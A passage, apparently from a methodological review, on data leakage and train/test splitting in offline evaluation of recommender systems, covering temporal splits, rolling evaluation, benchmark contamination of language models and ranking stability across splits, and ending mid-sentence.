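A later cutoff leaves more rows for training and shortens the test period, but leaves fewer test users. Gusak and colleagues measured this on eight logs, four of which appear here.

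| Log and its length | Cutoff at 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, 1,038 days | 1,780 users, 818 days | 1,210 users, 790 days | 810 users, 617 days | 550 users, 400 days |
| MovieLens-20M, 7,385 days | 31,700 users, 1,994 days | 18,600 users, 1,100 days | 10,800 users, 569 days | 5,750 users, 201 days |
| Diginetica, 152 days | 12,700 users, 20 days | 6,350 users, 9 days | 3,290 users, 4 days | 1,860 users, 2 days |
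| Zvuk, 91 days | 10,800 users, 16 days | 8,430 users, 8 days | 6,570 users, 4 days | 4,730 users, 2 days |

The number of users determines how small a difference the test can detect. If the true hit rate is 10%, a test on 8,430 users gives a 95% margin of about 0.6 percentage points, and a test on 550 users gives about 2.5 points, a quarter of the score itself. (Comparing two systems on the same users usually narrows the margin.)

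The length of the test period determines the horizon. At the 0.9 quantile, Zvuk and Diginetica give a test period of roughly a week with thousands of users, and a company might leave a model in service for a week before retraining it. The audit by Volodkevich and colleagues shows that the same quantile on MovieLens-1M gives a test period of more than two years, 76% of the log's length. Most of the ratings were made near the start of the log, so the last tenth are spread over the remaining years. Even the 0.975 quantile leaves a test period of 400 days with only 550 users. No quantile fixes this, so MovieLens-1M is a poor log for a temporal split.

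In the audit, every test user on Diginetica was new. Each "user" in this log is a single visit, lasting about five minutes on average, so almost none has interactions on both sides of a cutoff. The same holds for Dressipi, a log from fashion shopping, and on MovieLens-20M 82.6% of test users are new. A matrix factorisation model has no learned vector for these users, but a sequential model can still serve them because it needs only the items from the current visit. Some researchers delete every test user who is missing from the training data, which would leave no test users on Diginetica.

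New items also accumulate after the cutoff. On Diginetica, the share of test interactions with cold items rises from nearly 20% at the start of the test period to 40% at the end. Whether to keep these targets depends on what the test is for. On Dressipi, where 32.59% of the targets were cold items, keeping them lowered NDCG@10 from 0.1343 to 0.0965.

Keeping more data for training is a weaker argument for leave-one-out when user histories are short. Holding out two items per user removes about a quarter of the log when the average history has eight or nine items. On the four logs with histories of about that length, Gusak and colleagues found that leave-one-out left less training data than any of their temporal splits.

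### Rolling evaluation

A single cutoff gives one score for one period, which might include a holiday season or a change to the site. Rolling evaluation repeats the split with later and later cutoffs. *CVTT* (cross-validation through time; Andronov and Kolesnikov, 2022) divides the log into equal periods and runs the whole procedure, including tuning, once per round. With six months of data, the rounds look like this:

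| Round | Train on months | Validate on month | Retrain on months | Test on month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 3 | 1–3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 4 | 1–4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 5 | 1–5 | 6 |

Month 3 is test data in round 1, validation data in round 2 and training data after that. No test data leaks into the model, because each round's test month is later than all the data used for training and validation. Each model also predicts at most one month ahead. This procedure takes more computing time than a single temporal split. Andronov and Kolesnikov try 25 configurations per round, so the four rounds above need 104 training runs, compared with 26 for a single split.

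They report that the performance of the four recommenders they tested changed over time on all three of their logs, which hold film reviews, film ratings and business reviews. In some new periods, the scores of three methods shifted sharply while the fourth, a neural network, was unaffected. A single average hides these changes, so an improving system and a declining one can have the same mean score even though only one is a good choice for next month.

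The table uses an expanding window, in which the training data keep growing. A fixed-length window instead drops the oldest period whenever it adds a new one. Andronov and Kolesnikov compared the expanding window with windows of one, three and five periods. The expanding window was best in only two of twelve combinations of log and method, apparently because old data hurt the results in the others.

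Shortening the training window can change which system scores higher. Hidasi and Czapp trained the neural recommender GRU4Rec and a neighbour method on windows of different lengths. Both got worse as the window shrank, but GRU4Rec lost more. Its Recall@5 was 5.7% higher than the neighbour method's on the full training set and 29.6% lower when both had only the last 14 days. A paper that fixes the window's length should therefore explain the choice.

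### Leaks that survive a correct cutoff

A split can put every row on the right side of the cutoff and still leak information from after the cutoff. The most common cause is probably a popularity filter. Researchers often delete users and items with few interactions, usually fewer than five, before they split the log. Mancino and colleagues found that such filters make up over half of the operations researchers apply to interaction logs.

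Suppose two films come out in March and each has three views by the cutoff on 31 March. In April one gets 40 more views and the other gets none. A filter that requires at least five views, applied to the whole log, keeps the first film and deletes the second, so views from after the cutoff determine which film stays in the training data. If the filter counted only views before the cutoff, it would delete both films, and the 40 April views would become cold targets.

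Careful researchers make this mistake too. Gusak and colleagues and Volodkevich and colleagues both run a five-interaction filter on the whole log before splitting it. Andronov and Kolesnikov go further and say they keep only users and items that were active in every period, which nobody could know in advance. Their filter cut the Amazon film reviews from 889,000 users to 6,135. (It kept 126,000 of the 138,000 MovieLens-20M users, which is hard to square with that rule, since half of the people in that log were active for about an hour or less.)

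#### Features and documents that change after their date

A shop's product table normally holds current values. If a researcher joins it to a log from March, a product may appear with the price, description or "bestseller" tag it acquired in May. Mancino and colleagues advise limiting every feature that can change to the values available at the time of prediction, which is possible only if the old versions were saved.

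In *Ocean4Rec*, a study of film recommendations on Samsung televisions, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) set the cutoff at 31 March 2026 and test on data from 1 to 27 April. They build user profiles only from clicks between January and March, generate the candidate films with models trained on data up to the cutoff, and compute each film's age as of 31 March. They also fix the weights of their scoring formula before looking at any April data. They acknowledge that their audit is incomplete. They did not publish snapshots of the film catalogue, so nobody can check whether a film's description changed after the cutoff.

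Systems that search the live web have the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers test language models as forecasters by asking about events that have already happened and limiting the model's web search to pages dated before the event. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), this limit fails because sites update pages without changing the date, sidebars show current news, and search engines often don't know when a page first appeared. In one example, a search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page supposedly from 14 January that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that such leaks substantially inflate forecasters' measured skill.

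*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses four layers of defence against leaks of later information. The search engine filters results by date, a language model then checks each result for signs of later information, data tools reject requests for later dates, and the system blocks the sites that publish the answers.

*OracleProto* (2026) measured how much gets through a filter of this general kind. Of 10,000 search results that passed, a language model labelled 137 (1.37%) as stating a fact from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 of the results the model had cleared, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. At a rate of 1.37%, a forecaster that reads 20 results per question would see at least one leak on about 24% of questions if leaks were independent. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, which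 would lower that share.

#### Labels that arrive late

A row dated before the cutoff can still carry a label that was recorded after it. Suppose a shop logs a click on 30 March and marks the same row as a purchase when the order comes in on 4 April. With a cutoff of 31 March, the row belongs in the training set, but the purchase label does not, because the shop had seen only the click by then. *Leakage in data mining* gives a rule that prevents this error, which is to record when each piece of information became known. If the log stores one date for the event and another for the label, the researcher can rebuild the training data as they stood on the cutoff date.

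Late labels also distort the end of the log, because clicks from the last few days have not had time to turn into purchases. A test period that runs up to the final row counts some future buyers as non-buyers, so it should stop early enough for the labels to arrive.

#### Tied timestamps

Many logs record several interactions by one user with the same timestamp. In MovieLens-1M, this affects more than half of all ratings. The true order of these interactions is lost, and their order in the file replaces it. Hidasi and Czapp point out that MovieLens-10M comes sorted by user and film number. Two people who rated the same three films in different orders therefore end up with identical sequences, and a sequential model can learn the film numbering.

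To see how much this matters, they removed the part of GRU4Rec that models sequences and scored the model again on a split by date. Recall@20 fell by 25% on MovieLens-10M but by only 4% on Amazon Beauty. They attribute the benefit of modeling sequences on MovieLens to the artificial order. Volodkevich and colleagues tested this more directly by shuffling the tied rows. Shuffling lowered NDCG@10 by up to 9.5% under leave-one-out, but they saw no such effect under a temporal split with last targets. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though the experiments used different models and versions of MovieLens.

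Mancino and colleagues suggest breaking ties by a fixed rule such as the original row number. That makes the split repeatable, but on MovieLens-10M it would also preserve the misleading order. If the researcher instead draws a random order once and publishes it, the split is still repeatable and the row numbering doesn't affect the test.

#### Random validation inside a temporal split

Some researchers hold out the test set by date and then draw the validation rows at random from the rest. The test score remains valid, but the researcher has tuned the system for an easier problem. Andronov and Kolesnikov compared random validation with validation by date. They tuned four methods on three logs, using both an expanding and a fixed window, and tested on later data each time. Tuning by date gave the better test score in 18 of 24 comparisons. The main exception was the neural method with an expanding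 window, which did better after random validation.

#### Models trained on later text

Many recent recommenders use a language model, or a smaller pretrained encoder that turns item descriptions into lists of numbers. The cutoff applies to the interaction log but not to the text these models were trained on. If the cutoff is in 2015, a language model from 2025 has already been trained on text about which films later became classics.

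A language model may also have memorised the test data itself. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites earlier work which found that LLaMA and OpenAI models had memorised MovieLens-1M, and that those that had memorised more of it also made better recommendations.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, produced such a leak on purpose. They fine-tuned a language model, Vicuna-7B, on a tenth of a benchmark log, including test rows, mixed with six times as much data from unrelated logs. They built seven recommenders on both the clean and the contaminated model and compared them by AUC, the chance that a recommender scores a liked item above a disliked one. Across two benchmarks, the contaminated version scored higher in six cases and lower in eight. On Amazon-Book, BinLLM fell from 0.8207 to 0.7456 and PersonPrompt rose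 from 0.7209 to 0.7712, which reversed their order. The declines probably come from the unrelated data, since relevant leaked data raised scores in the same study. Contamination can therefore change how systems rank, and it is hard to predict whether it will raise or lower a particular system's score.

The obvious remedy is to test on data newer than the model's training text. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) does this for a retrieval task in biology. In a CRISPR screen, researchers alter thousands of genes in cells and record which changes affect, say, resistance to a drug. The system receives a description of the experiment and returns the 100 genes most likely to affect the result. The benchmark uses screens published before 2021 for training (1,349 entries), those from 2021 for validation (218) and later ones for the test (334). Language models were probably trained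 on text about many of the test screens, so the benchmark adds 19 screens published between September 2025 and April 2026.

The main score is a version of NDCG@100 in which a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

| System | Test set | Recent screens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1570 | 0.1113 | -29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1470 | 0.0982 | -33% |
| Genes ranked by how often they mattered in similar training screens | 0.1334 | 0.0888 | -33% |
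| Neural network trained on the benchmark's own training set | 0.0565 | 0.0660 | +17% |

De Brouwer and colleagues interpret the fall in the language models' scores, alongside the neural network's steadier result, as consistent with memorisation. The third row weakens that interpretation, because the score from counting genes in the training screens fell just as much, and that method uses no language model and cannot benefit from memorised papers. The recent screens also differ in kind, with 17 of the 19 measuring molecular outputs such as gene activity, compared with about 12% of the test set. A regression on Gemini 3 Pro's scores gives better evidence of memorisation. The model did better on screens with more citations, which its training text is more likely to have covered, and citations explained most of the apparent effect of publication year.

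A test set of recent data also goes out of date as newer models train on text that includes it, so the set needs newer data. De Brouwer and colleagues plan to add newly published screens every quarter.

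## Experiments that add future interactions to the training data

A split by date takes more work than leave-one-out and often leaves fewer test users, so it matters how much adding later records to the training data changes the results. Comparing two splits doesn't isolate this effect, because they usually differ in their test users as well as their training data. In their leakage study, Ji and colleagues kept the test users fixed and added later data to the training set one year at a time. The first version, *On Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2020), covered two models on MovieLens, and the full study covered four models and four logs.

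### Ten years of data in yearly blocks

Ji and colleagues took ten years of each log and cut them into yearly blocks. The test users were those whose last interaction fell in year 5, and that interaction was the target. The first training set covered years 1 to 5 without the targets, the second added year 6, and so on up to year 10. The final training set differed from the one leave-one-out would use only in including the other users' last interactions. They then repeated the experiment with test users from year 7.

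| Log | Test users, year 5 | Training rows, years 1–5 | Training rows, years 1–10 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-25M (films) | 3,171 | 2,489,066 | 9,805,754 | 3.9 times |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 3,093 | 878,494 | 3,124,122 | 3.6 times |
| Amazon-music | 829 | 18,283 | 114,004 | 6.2 times |
| Amazon-electronic | 652 | 234,398 | 1,751,586 | 7.5 times |

The four models come from different families. BPR is a matrix factorisation model that learns to rank the items a user has interacted with above the rest, and NeuMF adds a neural network to matrix factorisation. LightGCN treats the log as a graph of users and items and spreads information along its links. SASRec models each user's history as a sequence. Ji and colleagues retuned every model for every run, using the test users' second-to-last interactions as validation targets. They ranked all the items in the training data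 with each model, scored the top 20, and averaged three runs with different random seeds.

### Recommendations of items not yet released

The study treats an item's first rating in the log as its release date. One Yelp business, for example, got its first review after year 7 and then became popular. Once those reviews are in the training data, a model can recommend the business to someone who left Yelp in year 5, because collaborative filtering uses later users' interactions to make recommendations for earlier users.

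All four models recommended unreleased items on all four logs. The table gives the number of these items in the top-20 lists of the year-5 test users when training ran to year 10. The percentages are shares of all places in those lists.

| Log | BPR | NeuMF | LightGCN | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-25M | 4 (0.0%) | 15 (0.0%) | 15 (0.0%) | 993 (1.6%) |
| Yelp | 1,851 (3.0%) | 5,205 (8.4%) | 1,103 (1.8%) | 1,741 (2.8%) |
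| Amazon-music | 1,197 (7.2%) | 1,577 (9.5%) | 1,152 (6.9%) | 1,980 (11.9%) |
| Amazon-electronic | 200 (1.5%) | 2,655 (20.4%) | 260 (2.0%) | 12 (0.1%) |

An unreleased item can never be a hit, so each one wastes a place. Unreleased items take very few places on MovieLens, probably because people keep rating old films for years. They also take fewer places for the year-7 test users, never more than about 3%.

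For the year-5 test users, the count rose with every added year in only one of the 16 combinations of model and log, NeuMF on Yelp, although Ji and colleagues describe an upward trend. SASRec's count on Amazon-electronic was 216, 625, 487, 20 and 12 as years 6 to 10 were added in turn.

In the runs whose training data stop at the end of the test year, the count is exactly zero for every model, log and test year. This is suspicious because the training data include the rest of the test year, so a user who left in February could well have received an item first rated in June. My best guess is that the count covers only items from later years, in which case the true numbers are higher.

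### Lists that drift away from the leak-free ones

Two runs of the same neural model on the same data give somewhat different lists, because training starts from random numbers. To see whether later data change the lists by more than this randomness does, Ji and colleagues trained SASRec and LightGCN seven times on each training set, always using the settings that worked best without the later years. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two top-20 lists with ten items in common have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33.

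For each test user, the seven lists from one training set give 21 pairs, whose average similarity shows the effect of the random seeds alone. Comparing the seven lists made without later years to the seven made with them gives 49 pairs. As later years were added, the average similarity of these 49 pairs fell and its gap from the average for the 21 pairs widened, so the change is larger than random seeds explain. This doesn't show that the dates of the added rows caused the change, because several million extra rows from the past would also have changed the lists.

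### Accuracy moves both ways

The next table gives the change in hit rate at 20 for the year-5 test users, relative to the run without later years. Each cell gives the lowest and highest change among the five runs that add later data.

| Model | MovieLens-25M | Yelp | Amazon-music | Amazon-electronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | -8.0% to +2.3% | -17.8% to +9.2% | +19.3% to +37.2% | +6.4% to +22.9% |
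| NeuMF | -4.1% to +0.9% | -6.1% to +18.3% | +39.6% to +65.6% | -38.1% to +14.3% |
| LightGCN | -3.8% to +11.1% | -0.3% to +10.8% | 0% to +22.8% | -9.7% to +22.4% |
| SASRec | -5.3% to +17.2% | -13.6% to +1.9% | -5.4% to +3.3% | -7.5% to +62.5% |

The change in NDCG@20 varies even more, from -35.5% (NeuMF on Amazon-electronic) to +89.5% (NeuMF on Amazon-music). Ji and colleagues conclude that the effect of leakage on accuracy is unpredictable and report similar results for year 7.

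The table makes the effect of later data look somewhat more unpredictable than it is, because the lowest and highest of five noisy results will often fall on either side of zero by chance. If later data had no effect, the run without later years would be the lowest of the six in about one cell in six, or 2.7 of the 16. It was lowest, or tied for lowest, in four. The sizes of the changes are better evidence of an effect than their signs, particularly NeuMF's gain of at least 39.6% in all five runs on Amazon-music.

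The two Amazon logs have the largest swings and the fewest test users. If the hit rate on Amazon-electronic were 5%, the 652 users would produce about 33 hits, with a standard error of about 17% of the score. Averaging over three seeds doesn't reduce this error, because the users are the same each time, though comparing runs on the same users makes the difference between runs less noisy.

### The order of the models

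Leakage affected some models more than others, which can distort comparisons between them. The table lists the models from best to worst by hit rate for the year-5 test users. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between the two orders, from -1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

| Log | Trained on years 1–5 | Trained on years 1–10 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-25M | SASRec, BPR, NeuMF, LightGCN | SASRec, LightGCN, NeuMF, BPR | 0 |
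| Yelp | LightGCN, SASRec, BPR, NeuMF | LightGCN, BPR, SASRec, NeuMF | 0.67 |
| Amazon-music | LightGCN, BPR, SASRec, NeuMF | BPR, LightGCN, NeuMF, SASRec | 0.33 |
| Amazon-electronic | LightGCN, BPR, NeuMF, SASRec | LightGCN, SASRec, BPR, NeuMF | 0.33 |

These results do not fully support the claim by Ji and colleagues that comparing models is meaningless when the evaluation leaks. The best model stayed the same on three of the four logs, and some of the changes in rank look like noise between models with close scores. On Yelp, BPR and SASRec changed places three times as later years were added, and on MovieLens the order is the same with two extra years as with none. On Amazon-electronic, SASRec was last through year 8, then rose to third and then second, which looks more like a real effect. A researcher who used leave-one-out there would rank SASRec above BPR and NeuMF, although it was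 the worst of the four without the later years.

### Does leave-one-out overstate performance?

This evidence suggests that leave-one-out often inflates scores, as its critics often say, but it can also lower them. The largest gain is bigger than the largest loss in 10 of the 16 cells of the hit-rate table, and smaller in the other six.

Later data affect the score in at least two opposing ways. They give the model more examples of which items go together, which helps with old targets too. They also add items that the test user could not have chosen, and these take up places in the recommendation list. For NeuMF, the net effect differed by dataset. On Amazon-music, unreleased items took about a tenth of the places in its lists in the last run, yet its hit rate rose in every run. On Amazon-electronic they took a fifth, and its hit rate fell by as much as 38.1%.

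The places wasted on unreleased items can't account for that whole fall. If unreleased items fill four of 20 places, the other 16 still show the model's best real candidates and should keep at least 16/20 of the hits, so the loss should be about 20% at most. The rest may be noise, or the model may have learned the tastes of later years and fit those of year 5 less well. Ji (2024), in *Impact of Temporal Context on Recommender Systems Along Global Timeline*, a doctoral thesis that includes the leakage study, concludes from further experiments that training should give priority to interactions close to the moment of prediction, and rows from five years later are far from it.

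Ji and colleagues reject deleting unreleased items from the lists before scoring. Doing so would free the places those items take up, but the model would still have learned from data that did not exist at the time of the prediction.

#### More data or later data

Adding future interactions also increases the size of the training set by a factor of 3.6 to 7.5, so the study can't separate the benefit of knowing the future from the benefit of having more data. The distinction matters for explaining the result and for predicting what would happen on another log, but it hardly matters to a company estimating its score at launch, which would have neither the future interactions nor the extra rows.

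Liu (2025), in *Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, ran a related experiment that included the missing control for training-set size. The thesis compares nine sequential recommenders under leave-one-out and under a split with one cutoff time for all users, which has fewer training rows. Liu then randomly deleted rows from the leave-one-out training set until the two sets were about the same size, and repeated the comparison. The table shows how far NDCG@10 under the cutoff split fell below leave-one-out.

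| Log | Full leave-one-out training set | Training set cut to equal size |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | -90.0% | -88.9% |
| Amazon Beauty | -78.3% | -69.8% |
| Yelp | -53.1% | -14.2% |
| Steam (video games) | -16.5% | -2.6% |

The number of rows therefore accounted for most of the apparent inflation on Yelp and Steam, but little of it on the other two logs. The rest cannot be attributed entirely to leakage, because the cutoff split tests only users who were active after the cutoff, and these users may be harder to predict.

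Liu also found that, in the leave-one-out test, predictions scored considerably higher for users who had stopped before the cutoff than for those who were still active. The users who stopped early have the most later data in the training set, so this result fits the view that leakage inflates scores, although these users may also have been easier to predict.

#### Leaks in the reference run

The run without later years still has leakage because it trains on all of year 5, so a user who left in January is evaluated with a model that has learned from the following eleven months. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this run has the least leakage of the series, but later treat it as having none. They also filtered three of the four logs before splitting them into years, keeping only users and items with at least five or ten interactions over the whole decade, so ratings from year 9 could affect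 which items stayed in the training data.

If the first few months of later data cause most of the damage, the study's baseline already includes it, and the percentages measure only the effect of adding further years. Yearly blocks are too coarse to show whether this is the case.

### How much a few weeks can leak

Hidasi and Czapp analysed shopping logs that cover weeks or months, so their results give some idea of leakage over shorter periods. The table shows the share of item-to-item steps (a view of one product followed by a view of another) in their test data that also occur in the training data.

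| Log | Length | Leave-one-out | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees46 | about 2 months | 52.5% | 42.2% |
| RetailRocket | about 4.5 months | 36.4% | 24.3% |
| Coveo | 18 days | 37.0% | 38.1% |

A recommender that only remembers which product followed which can never score a hit on a step it hasn't seen. For such a system, these shares are a ceiling on the hit rate, and on RetailRocket leave-one-out raises the ceiling by half. Recommenders that generalise have no such limit. GRU4Rec, the neural recommender in the same study, reached a Recall@20 of 0.52 on RetailRocket with a split by date. That is why Hidasi and Czapp argue on their poster that overlapping periods mainly flatter methods that memorise. (One sentence in the paper has drift smaller when the periods do not overlap, but the figures and the poster show the opposite.)

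They attribute the Coveo result to the log's short length. The products on sale and shoppers' habits have little time to change in 18 days, so a step from the final day is about as likely to have occurred before as a step from the middle of the log. Leave-one-out still trains on later data, but those data add little new.

A second comparison uses leave-one-out throughout and changes only which visitors' last steps are tested, either those of randomly drawn visitors or those of the most recent ones. The share was 72.9% with random visitors and 67.6% with recent ones on Rees46, 48.7% and 39.7% on RetailRocket, and 44.4% and 45.0% on Coveo. Choosing recent visitors reduces the overlap in time between training and test data, and the share falls when the log is long enough for drift.

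These figures measure how easy the test is, and Hidasi and Czapp did not train models on both splits to see how much their scores would differ. Still, a ten-point gap in a two-month log suggests that the year of mixed data in Ji and colleagues' reference run could matter a good deal, at least for shops. Leakage can also be widespread in short logs. Volodkevich and colleagues audited leave-one-out on Diginetica, which covers 152 days, and found that the training and test periods overlap completely and that leakage affects 89% of the targets.

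### Training along the timeline

Ji and colleagues propose a timeline scheme instead of a single temporal split, because a short test period may hold too few test cases and a long one leaves the model out of date. The researcher sorts all interactions by date and marks some as tests, which can be random rows or each user's last one. The model then takes in the training rows in order, and at each test row it makes a prediction from what it has learned so far and the items available at that moment. Test cases can therefore come from the whole log without any leakage, even within a year.

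Prequential evaluation, the extreme version, uses every row first as a test example and then as a training example. A looser version updates the model once a week and tests it on the following week, which amounts to rolling evaluation with short periods. *RecNextEval* (2026) is software for this looser version. For example, it might release the data from January and February for training, hold back everything later, and then move on to March and April.

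The strict version needs models that can learn from one new row at a time, but most published recommenders train on the whole dataset at once. Researchers can still test these recommenders by retraining them at the start of every window.

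## Experiments that score the same recommenders under different splits

Ji and colleagues kept the test users fixed and changed the training data. A more practical question for a researcher choosing between two published recommenders is whether the winner under leave-one-out would also win under a temporal split. To find out, you train the same set of recommenders under both splits, rank them by score under each, and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen pair of recommenders has the same order in both rankings with probability (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the rankings agree on three pairs in four, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on half, as you would expect from two random orders.

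### Seven recommenders on two grocery logs

Meng and colleagues ran the earlier of the two main comparisons in 2020. They used two logs of grocery purchases, Ta-Feng and Dunnhumby, and three splits: leave-one-out with the last item, leave-one-out with the last basket, and a temporal split that tests on the latest 20% of baskets. They compared two older factorisation methods (NMF and BPR), three neural models (NeuMF, VAECF and NGCF) and two models built for groceries (Triple2vec and VBCAR), all with their inventors' recommended settings.

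| Log | Score | Best when the last item is the target | Best under the temporal split | Kendall's tau between the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ta-Feng | NDCG@10 | Triple2vec | NGCF | 0.81 |
| Ta-Feng | Recall@10 | NGCF | NGCF | 0.71 |
| Dunnhumby | NDCG@10 | Triple2vec | VBCAR | 0.81 |
| Dunnhumby | Recall@10 | Triple2vec | Triple2vec | 0.90 |

The weak models stayed near the bottom of the rankings, and most of the changes in order were among the strong models, where researchers most need a reliable ranking. Triple2vec tended to do better under leave-one-out with the last item held out. The same four researchers had introduced VBCAR the year before using a temporal split, and it tended to do better under that split.

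Scores from different splits are not on the same scale. On Dunnhumby, Triple2vec's NDCG@10 rises from 0.30 under leave-one-out to 0.68 under the temporal split, while its Recall@10 falls from 0.44 to 0.15. These changes are weak evidence about the model's quality. The temporal test set holds about 78 purchases per user, so a model can easily fill ten places with hits, but ten places can't cover all 78 purchases.

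Seven models make only 21 pairs, so a few swaps in rank could be due to chance. Meng and colleagues therefore generated 230 configurations of three of the stronger models by varying settings such as the learning rate. Tau for NDCG@10 ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 across pairs of splits, which means that two splits ranked roughly 76% to 88% of the configuration pairs the same way.

Some of that disagreement probably comes from the filters, not the splits. For the leave-one-out tests, the researchers removed products with fewer than ten purchases. For the temporal test, they removed products with fewer than 20, along with users with short histories. On Ta-Feng, that left 9,238 users and 7,857 products for the leave-one-out tests, and 1,997 users and 2,017 products for the temporal test. A model that does well on a catalogue of 2,017 frequently bought products might not do well on one nearly four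 times as large.

Chance is another source of disagreement. On Dunnhumby, VBCAR took first place from Triple2vec with an NDCG@10 of 0.6804 against 0.6761, a difference of 0.6%. Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2023) give some idea of how much chance can matter in *The Effect of Random Seeds for Data Splitting on Recommendation Accuracy*. They trained simple recommenders on nine logs and repeated a random 80/20 split 20 times, changing only the random seed. On one log, the scores of a neighbour method judged on its top recommendation alone ranged from 5.3% below the average to 6.3% above it. The spread was smaller for longer lists. A temporal split has no seed, so the researcher sees only one score, although moving the cutoff by a week would also change the test cases.

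### Three hundred configurations against a realistic reference

In 2025, Gusak and colleagues also compared splits for sequential recommenders, using eight logs and the same filter under every split. They trained three neural models, SASRec, GRU4Rec and BERT4Rec. Their version of SASRec compares the correct item with every item in the catalogue during training, and BERT4Rec learns by filling in hidden items in a user's history. SASRec and BERT4Rec each had 108 configurations, and GRU4Rec had 104.

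Their reference was a temporal split at the 0.9 quantile with successive targets, and they measured how well the other options reproduced its ranking of the configurations. The table gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the eight logs.

| Split and target | Tau, hit rate at 10 | Tau, NDCG@10 | Pairs in the same order (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, random target | 0.91 | 0.91 | about 96% |
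| Temporal, last target | 0.83 | 0.83 | about 92% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 | 0.71 | about 86% |
| Temporal, first target | 0.70 | 0.62 | about 81% |
| Temporal, all targets together | 0.57 | 0.43 | about 72% |

Leave-one-out reverses the order of about one pair of recommenders in seven. That is worse than a temporal split with a last or random target, but better than a temporal split that scores one list against everything the user did later. Switching from leave-one-out to the second kind of temporal split can therefore move results further from the reference. This is an easy mistake, because most toolkits that can split by date lack next-item targets. Seven of the eight toolkits that Gusak and colleagues checked offer leave-one-out, which always has next-item targets.

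The two MovieLens logs are exceptions. On MovieLens-1M the last target agreed with the reference no better than leave-one-out did, and on MovieLens-20M it agreed noticeably less. Gusak and colleagues suspect that the last rating in a MovieLens history is somehow unusual. The reference is also doubtful on both logs, because its test period spans years.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to leave-one-out. The four other options score the same trained models as the reference, and the last and random targets are among the successive ones. The last, first and random targets also use the same test users as the reference, while the "all targets" option leaves out users who first appear after the cutoff. Leave-one-out needs a separate training run on different rows and tests every user, so its rankings would differ a little from the reference even without any leakage. Gusak and colleagues' retraining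 results give a rough measure of this difference. When they retrained their configurations on the training and validation rows together and tested them on the same targets again, tau between the scores before and after was between 0.6 and 0.9. The 0.71 for leave-one-out is in that range, so a good part of its disagreement with the reference could come from retraining alone.

#### Whether the winner changes

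Nobody would publish most of the 320 configurations, and the ranking of the models at their best settings is usually what matters. Gusak and colleagues therefore also compared the models at those settings, adding a neighbour method for sequences as a fourth. The ranking under leave-one-out was close to the rankings under successive, last or random targets. SASRec was the strongest on average, and GRU4Rec and the neighbour method were often at the bottom. On the two Amazon logs, Beauty and Sports, the ranking was the same for every choice of target after the cutoff.

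The larger reversals in ranking came from the choice of target. On MovieLens-1M, SASRec ranked first with successive targets and last when all later items counted together as the target.

These results only partly support the warning in the paper's abstract that the choice of split can change model rankings and deployment decisions. Leave-one-out changed the order of hundreds of configurations, but usually not the order of the four best. It would therefore mislead someone choosing settings, such as the number of layers, more than someone choosing between well-tuned model families. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much performance a wrong choice loses, and swapping two configurations that differ by 0.1% is harmless.

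The study can't establish which split predicts success in deployment, because Gusak and colleagues chose successive targets for their realism but did not check the reference against results from a live platform. A tau of 0.91 therefore measures agreement with a plausible proxy for deployment.

### How much validation and retraining matter

The same models were also used to compare validation sets for choosing settings. When the test used successive targets, tau between validation and test NDCG@10 was 0.83 for validation by date with successive targets, 0.82 for validation by date with last targets, 0.82 for validation on each user's last item before the cutoff, and 0.80 for validation on a random group of held-out users. The differences are tiny, and on Beauty the last two options, which are leaky, both did better than validation by date.

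The choice of validation target had a much larger effect. Validation by date gave 0.59 with the first target and 0.44 with all targets together. A researcher with limited time should therefore worry more about what the model has to predict during validation than about a small leak between the training and validation rows.

Retraining on the validation data greatly changes the apparent gap between the two kinds of split. The table gives the NDCG@10 of the best SASRec configuration on two logs, before and after this retraining.

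| Log | Split and target | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Leave-one-out | 0.059 | 0.065 |
| Beauty | Temporal, last | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Beauty | Temporal, successive | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Diginetica | Leave-one-out | 0.181 | 0.157 |
| Diginetica | Temporal, last | 0.154 | 0.161 |
| Diginetica | Temporal, successive | 0.149 | 0.160 |

Without retraining, the temporal score with successive targets is 63% below the leave-one-out score on Beauty and 18% below it on Diginetica. After retraining, it is 38% below on Beauty and 2% above on Diginetica. Some of the apparent inflation under leave-one-out is therefore due to a stale model under the temporal split. The gap that remains on Beauty may come from leakage or from harder test cases, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

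On Diginetica, SASRec scores nearly the same under the temporal and leave-one-out splits, even though every test user is new under the temporal split and Volodkevich and colleagues found no cold users or items under leave-one-out. New users presumably lower a sequential model's scores only slightly.

### A recommender with no training

In 2026 a much simpler method did well under both splits. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*, built a recommender with no learned parameters. It makes a graph of the training data, with a link from one product to another whenever somebody interacted with the second right after the first. To make a recommendation, it starts from the user's last product, collects products that are one, two or three links away, and scores each one:

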